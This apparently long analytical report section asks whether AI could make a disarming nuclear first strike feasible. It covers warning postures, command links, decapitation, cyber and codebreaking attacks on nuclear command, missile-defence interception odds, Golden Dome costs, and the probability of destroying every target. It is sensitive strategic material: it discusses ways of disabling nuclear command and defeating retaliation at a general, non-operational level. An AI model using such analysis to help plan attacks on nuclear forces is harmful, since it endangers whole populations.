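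An attacker without enough submarines might put warheads in orbit. If they were disguised as Pimpale proposes, they could come down with only a few minutes' warning, or possibly none. But a satellite in low orbit passes over a particular silo only at certain times, and bringing a warhead down quickly takes a lot of fuel. To hit hundreds of silos at once, the attacker would need many such satellites in the right positions.

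AI would add relatively little to these attacks. Pimpale himself thinks defeating launch on warning depends less on AI than any other part of a disarming strike does, because fast submarine-launched missiles already exist. AI might improve their guidance and help coordinate months of preparation.

### American, Russian and Chinese warning postures

All three countries have infrared satellites and ground radars, and their policies allow launch on warning. They seem to differ in how much they depend on launching on warning.

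American policy permits launch on warning but does not require it. A 1981 presidential directive told planners to leave the Soviet Union unsure how the United States would respond, but not to rely on launching missiles before an attack was certain. In 1997 a White House official described the policy as waiting for "actual detonations before retaliating". Pimpale thinks this is very probably still the practice. If so, American planners already accept that they may lose their silo missiles and rely on submarines to retaliate. The silo missiles carry 400 of about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads. An attacker who destroyed them before they could be launched would still face the submarines, which are the main threat.

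Russia has moved in the other direction, toward launching on warning. The Soviet Union expected many of its silos and mobile launchers to survive an attack, and its early warning satellites were unreliable. A policy Vladimir Putin announced in 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air and space attack is under way and has crossed its border. Russia has six of a planned ten modern warning satellites, and its radars now cover every direction. But it cannot place radars close to American missile fields, whereas the United States has had warning radars in Greenland and Britain for decades.

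Analysts believe that a group of Chinese satellites watches for missile launches, and a Chinese military text states that China could retaliate after confirming a launch but before the enemy's warheads exploded. In peacetime, though, China could do this only with missiles that already carried their warheads.

Pimpale suspects that all three governments would wait for at least one nuclear explosion before ordering a full retaliation. This would help an attacker whose warheads all landed at nearly the same time. If they landed over several minutes, the first explosion would confirm the attack, and the defender could still launch from some of the remaining silos. A state can prepare to launch sooner, but this raises the risk of acting on a false alarm.

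### How a launch order reaches the forces

American nuclear command and communications consist of more than 150 systems, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours. They include warning satellites and radars, detectors that confirm nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command posts, and the links that carry orders to the forces. Every American GPS satellite carries explosion detectors, so an attacker would have to disable a large constellation to prevent the United States from confirming an attack.

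Each way of sending an order has different weaknesses. The table draws on Pimpale's account, which deals mainly with the American system.

| Link | Forces it can reach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried cables | Silos and other fixed sites | Cheap to duplicate | An attacker who knows the routes can cut them |
| High-frequency radio | Mobile launchers, aircraft and fixed sites | Travels hundreds of miles | Nuclear explosions can disrupt the upper atmosphere that reflects the signal |
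| Communications satellites | Most forces with a suitable antenna | American ones use frequencies that resist nuclear effects | Few satellites; the United States has 11 of these |
| Very low frequency radio | Submarines within tens of metres of the surface | Resists nuclear effects | Land transmitters are large, and aircraft send weaker signals |
| Extremely low frequency radio | Deeper Russian and Chinese submarines | Penetrates seawater well | Too slow to carry a launch order, so it only tells a submarine to come up and listen |

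The United States also has aircraft that can send orders to submarines through a long trailing antenna. The aircraft transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1,800 kilowatts from a land station, so an enemy could jam them more easily. Until 1991 the United States always kept some of these aircraft in the air. Pimpale expects that most of them would be on the ground if a surprise attack came today.

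He concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, but would struggle to cut off silos with several cable routes. The value of a delay depends on the weapon. Ten minutes could be enough to destroy a silo before its missile leaves, and a few hours might allow drones to find more mobile launchers. The same few hours would do little against missile submarines, because even ten attack submarines could need months to find them, and a hidden crew can still fire when the order arrives.

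An attacker would also have to destroy or disable satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. Missiles fired from the ground would take hours to reach them, which could give the target state warning. Weapons already in orbit nearby could strike with less warning, but the target state might notice them approaching its satellites.

Command bunkers are similarly difficult to destroy in the first few minutes. Lalwani said that some are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale describes a cancelled American design for an earth-penetrating weapon that could have destroyed targets at least 480 metres down. Because destructive depth grows with the cube root of explosive power, he calculates that an eightfold increase in power would double that depth to 960 metres, enough to threaten even Russia's Mount Yamantau complex, at 914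 metres. Existing designs are too heavy for missiles, however, so a bomber would have to carry the weapon through the target state's air defences.

### Killing the leaders

A decapitation strike is an attempt to kill the people who can order retaliation. In peacetime, enemies usually know where national leaders are, and capital cities are much easier to destroy than deep bunkers. All three major nuclear powers probably already have the weapons for such an attack. AI might help an attacker track leaders' movements.

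Killing a state's leaders might not prevent retaliation, because the state can arrange for someone else to take over. Past American presidents gave some military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. The present arrangements are secret, and neither the United States nor China has published a procedure for replacing leaders killed in an attack.

Pimpale's main estimate of the resulting delay is about 10 minutes, but elsewhere in the same post he refers to tens of minutes and to more than 30. No government has revealed how its commanders would confirm that everyone above them was dead, so outsiders can't determine how long the delay would be. Even 10 minutes would help an attacker trying to hit silos, because it would lengthen the quick 12-minute response in the earlier example to 22 minutes.

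Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister in case it loses contact with the government. If the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may include firing. Nobody outside government knows what the current letters say. An attacker therefore cannot assume that cutting off the submarine would keep its roughly 40 warheads from being used, and the loss of contact might help convince the commander that Britain had been destroyed.

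**Russia** reportedly still operates a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership was dead. Pimpale writes instead that it passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to fire. He cites an interview with Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said that planners had briefly considered full automation but rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. The interview makes Pimpale's version more likely, though the details remain secret. Under either version, destroying Moscow would not by itself prevent Russian retaliation.

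China may be the most exposed to decapitation in peacetime, because confusion at the top could delay the order to take its warheads out of storage as well as the order to launch them. But an attacker could not rule out that local commanders had instructions for such an attack.

A decapitation strike also has serious drawbacks for the attacker. Destroying a capital would kill far more people than accurate attacks on silos, and it might kill the only people able to surrender. A government that had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities might negotiate, while officers who inherited command after their capital was destroyed might feel less reason to hold back.

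### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

AI could help more with cyber attacks, because an AI system can search for software flaws entirely on a computer. A successful attack might blind warning sensors, corrupt their reports or delay a launch order, which could give other weapons time to reach their targets.

Nuclear command systems rely partly on old software, which almost certainly contains unknown flaws. States keep many of these systems disconnected from outside networks, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. Fearon expects states to isolate their systems more strictly as the threat grows.

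Backup channels for launch orders give further protection. Suppose a state can send an order through five separate channels, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the channels fail independently, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. Its chances improve if the channels share software, because one flaw might then disable several of them. Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to avoid this by using different software on different networks, and to use AI to find and repair flaws.

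The effects would probably also be temporary. As Fearon points out, engineers can restore a disabled command system, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system was working again. Malware that damaged the missiles themselves could have longer-lasting effects, but it would have to reach many different kinds of weapon.

An attacker would also have to get into the network well before the strike and stay there unnoticed. If the target state found the intrusion, it could remove the malware and raise its alert level. It might even interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

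The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real network, because a test could reveal the plan or start a war. It would have to test on a copy, and the results would be only as reliable as its knowledge of a highly secret system. AI could help the attacker build a more detailed copy and try more variations, but it could not confirm that the copy matched the original without information from inside the real network.

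A cyber attack is therefore a more plausible way to delay some launches than to prevent retaliation altogether. Even a delay of a few minutes could help the attacker if its submarine-launched missiles were already on their way to the silos.

### What AI codebreaking means for launch orders

Some parts of nuclear command cannot be isolated, because orders to submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers have to travel by radio. In 2025, Fearon thought states could protect these links by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI has since found weaknesses in some widely used encryption.

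On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

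Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. New equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Otto also reports that Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The result provides no practical way to break them, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

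None of this shows that anyone can read or forge a launch order. The announcements mainly concern public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. A nuclear command system has a limited number of known users, so it can deliver secret keys to them in advance and use symmetric encryption, in which both sides have the same key. Nobody outside these systems knows exactly which methods they use.

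AI has made some progress against symmetric encryption too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric method. The shortened version scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full one, and the attack did not affect any system in use. The same research seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, which recipients use to check that a message is genuine.

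These results make Fearon's confidence in encryption harder to justify over the long term. Military radios and satellites can stay in service for decades, and the National Security Agency warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A state with better AI might also find a weakness and keep it secret while its rival continued to use the equipment.

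An attacker can test some codebreaking methods privately, which is an advantage over malware. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A state could do this on its own computers without alerting anyone, if it knew which cryptographic scheme its rival used.

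Breaking the encryption would not stop a genuine order from arriving. The attacker would still have to block the signal or send a convincing false message, such as a cancellation. Codebreaking might be more useful before the strike, if it let the attacker read messages that revealed the positions of mobile launchers or the sailing dates of submarines.

### Why printed code tables are different

Most encryption is secure because nobody knows a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it, so a new discovery can break it. Encryption that uses a printed table of random numbers does not depend on such a problem.

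Suppose a commander wants to send the two-digit order 27, and the next number in the table is 58. The commander adds them and sends 85, dropping the first digit if the total reaches 100. A submarine crew with the same table subtracts 58 and recovers the order. An enemy who intercepts 85 learns nothing about the order, regardless of intelligence or computing power, because each of the 100 possible orders would produce 85 with exactly one table entry, and every entry is equally likely.

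This works only if the numbers are truly random, stay secret and are used for only one message. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of random numbers.

Printed codes can also show that an order is genuine. If the crew expects a particular random eight-digit code, a forger has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it on the first try. The crew can ignore further messages after a few wrong codes.

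Launch orders are short enough to encode with printed tables. The tables would be far too slow for the continuous data from warning satellites and radars, so those links still need ordinary encryption. AI codebreaking is therefore a greater danger to the information leaders receive about an attack than to the orders they send. To defeat the printed codes, an attacker would have to steal or copy the tables, recruit someone with access to them, or jam the radio signal.

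## Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence, the last of the attacker's five tasks, doesn't need to stop a full attack, because most of the target state's arsenal would already be gone. Pimpale expects the target to retaliate with a few dozen missiles, fired from scattered places by crews who may not be able to coordinate.

### How reliable the defence has to be

As with strikes on silos, a defence that is likely to stop any one warhead may still be unlikely to stop all of them. If it stops each warhead with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all *n* is *p*ⁿ. If nine warheads survive, a defence that stops each one 90 per cent of the time has a 39 per cent chance of stopping all nine. At 99 per cent, the chance is 91 per cent.

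| Surviving warheads | Each stopped 90% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 91% | 99% |
| 12 (one Chinese submarine) | 28% | 89% | 99% |
| 40 (one British submarine) | 1.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 80 (one American submarine) | 0.02% | 45% | 92% |

An attacker can intercept 99 per cent of the surviving missiles by combining two defences that each stop 90 per cent, but only if the defences fail for different reasons. If the same decoys work against both, the second defence adds little.

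No missile defence has intercepted close to 99 per cent of ballistic missiles in combat. Aschenbrenner's figure of 99 per cent for Israel's defence against Iran in April 2024 includes slow drones and cruise missiles. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, and about half of them failed on their own. Israel and its allies intercepted roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. At 80 per cent, the chance of stopping nine out of nine warheads is 13 per cent. Iran's missiles also flew at about 3 kilometres a second, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at more than 7.

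### Three chances to intercept a missile

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes after launch, a period called the boost phase. Satellites can easily detect the bright exhaust, and one hit can stop all the warheads because the missile hasn't released them yet. The main difficulty is getting an interceptor to the missile in time.

In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This leaves time for several shots, but decoys can coast alongside the warheads.

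The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so, so an interceptor has to be very fast and very close to the target. In the 1960s the United States developed one called Sprint, which Pimpale says reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Each battery protected such a small area that a large city might have needed several. A submarine crew could respond by aiming at a city without a battery.

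### Why decoys defeat midcourse defence

In space, a balloon released at the same speed as a warhead follows the same path, because there is almost no air to slow the balloon much more than the heavier warhead. The target state can coat balloons with aluminium so that they resemble warheads on radar. It can also put a warhead inside a balloon to make it look like a decoy.

American midcourse interceptors release a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by steering into it. Its infrared sensor detects the objects ahead as points of light about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. If a warhead and a decoy produce the same readings, better software won't help tell them apart, just as it won't help find a well-disguised missile truck.

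The target state could also explode a warhead in space to blind the radars. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across. Radars would have difficulty tracking anything in or behind it.

### The present American force

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for defence against intercontinental missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*. They are in Alaska and California and are mainly meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Russia has a local defence around Moscow. China has no publicly known national system, so it would have more to build before it could intercept missiles that survived its attack.

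The American interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the American Physical Society's 2025 study. The tests were easier than a real attack. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark sky. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. Breaking Defense reported in *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the findings of the study's first edition. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

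Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, as the test record suggests. If interceptors fail independently, four fired at one warhead have a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. Against nine warheads and no decoys, the United States could fire four at each and have about a 69 per cent chance of stopping them all. But if each warhead came with four convincing balloon decoys, the United States would face 45 objects with 44 interceptors, and its chance of stopping all nine warheads would fall below half of one per cent.

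The United States plans to add 21 newer interceptors, with the first expected around 2028. Pimpale thinks AI could make many more affordable by cutting the price of each from about $70 million to about $3 million. Each interceptor could carry tens of small kill vehicles. He considers it highly likely that a few hundred such interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, 320 in all.

On paper, a defence could stop all 320 warheads if there were no decoys. For a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it could miss only about one warhead in 3,000. Kill vehicles that succeed 55 per cent of the time could achieve this if ten attacked each warhead, which would take 3,200 kill vehicles. With nine convincing decoys per warhead, the defence would need 32,000.

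### Using lasers to find the real warheads

Pimpale would use lasers in space to sort warheads from decoys. A short pulse vaporises a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour pushes the object the other way. The same push changes the speed of a one-kilogram balloon decoy 300 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. Sensors could measure the difference, and interceptors would then attack only the heavy objects.

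Using a laser to tell warheads from decoys is more realistic than using one to destroy missiles, and it takes much less energy. The American Physical Society does not expect lasers that can destroy missiles to be feasible within 15 years. Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt laser in 2023, but destroying a missile would take about 3 megawatts. But nobody has shown that sorting decoys works against a real attack. The laser would have to hit every object in the cloud of warheads and decoys and measure its recoil within about 20 minutes. A warhead inside a balloon would be especially hard to identify, because the pulse would hit the balloon.

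### Why most space-based interceptors are out of position

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase avoids most of the decoy problem. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft usually have to be within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point. They therefore could not reach most missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, and the attacker would not know where to station them against a submarine that the first strike had missed. The attacker would have to put its interceptors in orbit.

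Like the radar satellites that search for mobile launchers, an interceptor in low orbit soon passes out of range. The fraction within range at any moment determines how many interceptors the attacker needs.

The Hwasong-18 is a North Korean solid-fuel missile whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect it and work out where it is going. To protect most of the United States, an interceptor has to hit it by about 165 seconds after launch, which leaves the interceptor 120 seconds to reach it. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 kilometres a second. Including the time spent accelerating, it can travel about 400 kilometres in 120 seconds. A circle with that radius covers roughly a thousandth of the Earth's surface, so on average one interceptor in a thousand would be close enough.

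An average of one interceptor in range is not enough, because at some moments there would be none. The American Physical Society calculated how many are needed to keep at least one in range at all times. The table gives its results for the Hwasong-18 and for the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuel missile that burns for 289 seconds.

| Attack | Interceptors fire almost automatically | 30 seconds to decide |
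|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in quick succession | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The figure of 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile is therefore correct for the Hwasong-18, but it is a minimum. It assumes that no interceptor fails and that nobody takes time to decide whether to fire. It also leaves Alaska and some northern American cities undefended.

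Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, co-chaired the study. The group's *Golden Dome* rounds the number of interceptors needed against ten solid-fuel missiles to 40,000 and says that building and launching them could cost about a trillion dollars. The Society bases its cost estimates on 2012 prices, however, and acknowledges that launches have since become much cheaper.

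The 30 seconds of decision time matter less to a state planning a first strike. It would know when the war was going to start, so it could set its interceptors to fire automatically at anything that took off from the target state's territory or the sea, though they might then attack a civilian space rocket. AI might also shorten the 45 seconds of detection and tracking. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) estimate that releasing interceptors after 15 seconds instead of 45 would reduce the number needed against four fast-burning missiles from about 9,100 to about 3,800.

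A hit in the boost phase may also leave the warhead intact. If so, the warhead falls short of its target and could explode in another country. A missile fired over the Arctic at the United States might drop its warhead on Canada.

### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to develop interceptors of this kind. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, which he later named Golden Dome. It would combine interceptors in space with others on land and at sea. That May he said it would cost 175 billion dollars and be working before the end of his term (Science News, *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*).

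A year later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting the order's goals would cost 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the purchase cost. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the office assumed that countering up to ten intercontinental missiles at once would take about 7,800 armed satellites. That is less than half the lower of the Physical Society's two figures for ten solid-fuel missiles. Lair and colleagues suspect that the office assumed interceptors could fire within about 15 seconds of a launch.

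General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, rejects such estimates. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes him telling lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out". But he has said that the space-based interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Defense One (2026) reported that the budget office's estimate falls to 448 billion dollars without them.

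The interceptors did not yet exist in May 2026. MeriTalk reported that the Space Force had signed 20 agreements, worth up to 3.2 billion dollars, with 12 companies to develop prototypes. It was still unclear whether the final design would include the interceptors. In September, Lair and colleagues noted that Guetlein still resisted giving details of the system. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has published a more optimistic argument that a layered defence with interceptors in space is "achievable today".

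The Congressional Budget Office does not expect such a system to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. But a system designed to stop ten missiles at once, two fewer than a Chinese missile submarine carries, could be useful against the missiles that survive a disarming strike.

### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

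Pimpale's proposed constellation would be nearly ten times as large as Starlink. He thinks the hardest case is a submarine firing its missiles in quick succession, because each interceptor works only once and the nearby ones soon run out.

His 100,000 interceptors seem to be enough against today's missiles. With 1,600 interceptors in orbit for each solid-fuel missile, they could engage about 62 missiles at once, or 31 if two interceptors attacked each missile. The Physical Society's constellation covers only latitudes up to about 45 degrees, and extending it to Russian submarines in the Arctic would take about a third more satellites. Even with that requirement, 100,000 interceptors could engage every missile on one submarine.

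The price is much more doubtful. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost 20 billion dollars, assuming that each one weighs 1,000 kilograms and costs 100,000 dollars, plus 100 dollars a kilogram to launch. The table compares this estimate with the cost under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Launch | Interceptors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
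| Pimpale's weight and launch price, with Lair and colleagues' price per interceptor ($1.3 million) | $10 billion | $130 billion | $140 billion |
| Starlink's planned cost of about $3 million per tonne, for 1,000-kilogram interceptors | Included in total | Included in total | $300 billion |
| Lair and colleagues' weight (715 kg), launch price (about $4,200 per kg) and price per interceptor | $300 billion | $130 billion | $430 billion |

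Pimpale's assumption about weight is reasonable. Lair and colleagues estimate that a satellite with a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 715 kilograms, though one with a 6-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 1,835 kilograms.

**Launch.** A price of 100 dollars a kilogram depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has predicted an operating cost of 20 dollars a kilogram, but that is not the price customers would pay. Lair and colleagues cite a report that a launch of Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, cost the company as little as 15 million dollars in 2024. In early 2026 SpaceX raised the price to customers to 74 million dollars. Putting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would take about 1,000 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, or about 5,700 Falcon 9 flights.

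The interceptor price is the weakest part of the estimate. Lair and colleagues describe 1.3 million dollars each as the extreme low end, and Pimpale's figure is 13 times lower. The SM-3 Block IIA, an existing American interceptor, costs almost 30 million dollars, though that price includes a rocket to launch it from the ground, and the United States buys only small numbers. Still, if AI cut that price tenfold, as Pimpale expects for military hardware in general, 100,000 interceptors would cost 300 billion dollars. He argues for a much lower price because AI would do nearly all the design work and factories would build interceptors in enormous numbers. But he admits that the sensors and optics may stay expensive, and that mass production depends on practical knowledge AI may not have.

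Satellites in such low orbits also last only about five years, so the attacker would have to replace 20,000 a year. At Lair and colleagues' prices this would cost about 86 billion dollars annually, roughly a tenth of the American defence budget. A superpower could pay that if it considered the system important enough, but the higher price would turn a modest programme into one of the largest weapons projects in history.

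### Faster-burning missiles

The target state could also make each interceptor less useful by building missiles that burn out sooner. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. An interceptor released after 45 seconds would then have 55 seconds to reach it, and would spend 41 of them accelerating. Its reach would fall from about 400 kilometres to about 140, and the constellation would have to be about eight times as large. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could engage about seven of these missiles at once, fewer than a single submarine carries.

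Russia and China would first have to design and build these missiles, which takes years, but they would not have to start from nothing. Lair and colleagues cite reports that Russia designed the Topol-M missile to burn much faster than its predecessor. In 2017 Russia also tested a missile on which each warhead had its own small rocket. An interceptor that arrived after the warheads had separated could destroy only one of them.

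### Weapons that avoid missile defence

Some weapons could reach the attacker without following the path that most missile defences are designed to block.

**Poseidon** is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, about 24 metres long, that is supposed to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. Russia claims it can travel at up to 100 knots, but nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works. At that speed it would take more than two days to travel 10,000 kilometres, which is slow for a first strike but fast enough for retaliation. Pimpale does not consider it a major threat, because it can hit only coastal targets and the attacker could protect major ports with active sonar and torpedoes. He also expects a first strike to destroy most of the submarines that carry it. But Russia might place some Poseidons on the seabed in advance, where they would survive the loss of those submarines. The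 attacker would then have to find them or guard every important stretch of coast.

**Hypersonic glide weapons** start on an ordinary ballistic missile, then separate and glide through the upper atmosphere, turning as they go. They avoid midcourse defences, which need a predictable path through space. Interceptors in orbit could still hit the missile before the glider separates. Gliders are heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three Avangard gliders, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Sarmat sits in a silo, so a first strike might destroy it before launch. Pimpale knows of no gliders on missile submarines today and guesses that a future submarine might carry three to five. The United States is developing an interceptor for gliders, but the country would need to place enough of them around all its major cities.

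Orbital weapons enter a low orbit and drop out of it near the target, so they can approach from an unexpected direction. A Russian missile could fly over the South Pole and avoid most American radars, which face north. China reportedly tested a glider on an orbital path in 2021. These weapons need large rockets, which Pimpale thinks would not fit on trucks or submarines. Like Sarmat, they would be most useful if the target state launched from its silos before the attacker's warheads landed.

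Cruise missiles fly low through the atmosphere, beneath any defence in space. Most have limited range, and the aircraft and submarines that carry them might not survive a first strike. Russia's Burevestnik has a nuclear engine meant to give it almost unlimited range, so that crews could launch it from deep inside Russia instead.

Fearon suggests smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, which would bypass every system in this section because a bomb already in place needs no missile. A hidden bomb deters the attacker only if its government knows or suspects the bomb is there, but announcing it would start a search and perhaps a war. The target state would also have to trust agents abroad with a nuclear weapon for years, with little control over what they did.

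The target state could instead explode the device on its own territory and let the wind carry radioactive fallout to the attacker. Pimpale considers using "salted" bombs for this, which contain a material such as cobalt that makes the fallout last longer. He estimates that deaths in the attacking country could range from tens of thousands to millions, depending on the number of bombs and how well people sheltered. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the target state would suffer far more than the attacker. The bombs would also be too large to move, so they would be as easy to strike as silos.

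## Confidence in a strike that cannot be rehearsed

An attacker that can do each of the five tasks well may still be unlikely to do all of them perfectly. Russia's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines total 337 targets, not counting bomber bases and command posts. Suppose an attacker faces 300 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and three survive on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300, its chance of missing each target must be no higher than about 1 in 6,000.

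Missile defence can make up for some of the misses. The last column of the table assumes that each surviving target fires one warhead and that the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number left out of 300 | Chance that none is left | Chance that no warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
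| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% | 99.5% |

These figures support pimpale's view that missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable, but they are too favourable to the attacker if a submarine survives. If eight American submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each, there is still an 8 per cent chance that at least one escapes. That submarine could fire 80 warheads, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would let about eight through.

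The odds also improve a great deal if the attacker only wants to limit damage. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, it has a 92 per cent chance of leaving no more than five intact.

### Errors that affect many targets at once

Failures in a real strike would often be linked. A bug in a guidance program, a wrong assumption about decoys or a leak could save many targets at once. The next table compares three attackers that each destroy, on average, 99 per cent of 300 targets.

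| How the failures are linked | Chance that no target survives | Chance that ten or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each target has a separate 1% chance of surviving | 5% | 0.1% |
| 90% chance that everything works; otherwise each target has a 10% chance of surviving | 90% | 10% |
| 99% chance that everything works; otherwise every target survives | 99% | 1% |

Linked failures make a perfect result more likely because they concentrate the misses in a few very bad outcomes. In the second case, the bad outcome leaves about 30 targets intact. In the third, the attacker has started a nuclear war without destroying anything.

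The simple calculation with 300 independent targets therefore exaggerates how hard complete success is. But linked failures also make the attacker's chances harder to know. An attacker can learn from test flights how often individual missiles break down, but not whether it is wrong about where an enemy hides its launchers, because the tests don't depend on that belief. Spare weapons don't help with this kind of mistake either, since two warheads aimed at the same decoy both miss the real launcher.

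### Weapons the attacker does not know about

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the target state has a class of weapon the attacker has never discovered, the attacker's confidence in complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, even if it tracks every known weapon perfectly. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the known weapons, its overall chance of complete success is about 86 per cent. Fearon's examples of what an attacker might miss include deeply buried stores of weapons and devices hidden in the oceans or in remote orbits.

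AI could help reduce this doubt by searching old images, purchase records and intercepted messages for signs of a secret programme. If such a search would find a hidden class of weapon 80 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the 10 per cent chance that one exists falls to about 2 per cent. If the search would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. But the attacker has to estimate how good its search is without any examples of successfully hidden programmes to test it on.

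### Models of whole strikes

Lieber and Press (2006) built the best-known model of an entire disarming strike, which simulates an American surprise attack on Russia. In *The End of MAD?*, they concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China in a first strike. They attributed this to steady improvement in American forces, a sharp decline in Russia's and very slow modernisation in China.

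The result depended on surprise. Lieber and Press expected an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal to fail, and gave a peacetime attack only "a reasonable chance of success". They also used the strictest standard. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website about Russian nuclear forces, noted that they meant the United States could destroy every Russian strategic launcher.

A strike can have a large chance of failure even if the average number of surviving targets is close to zero. The attack that Lieber and Press modelled used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points. Spread evenly, that would be three or four warheads for each aim point. If every warhead had the 84 per cent chance of success used earlier for silos, about 1.6 aim points would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be only 21 per cent. This calculation is an illustration and not Lieber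 and Press's finding, because they used their own estimates of accuracy and reliability.

In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters, Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007) questioned the model's political importance more than how it worked. Jeffrey Lantis, a political scientist, complained that it left little room for the intentions of individual leaders. Tom Sauer, a specialist in nuclear policy, argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack. By his standard, an attacker with only a reasonable chance of complete success would still be deterred.

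In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang simulated a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In each case he found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of an earlier seminar, says that China accepted this partly because it put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability.

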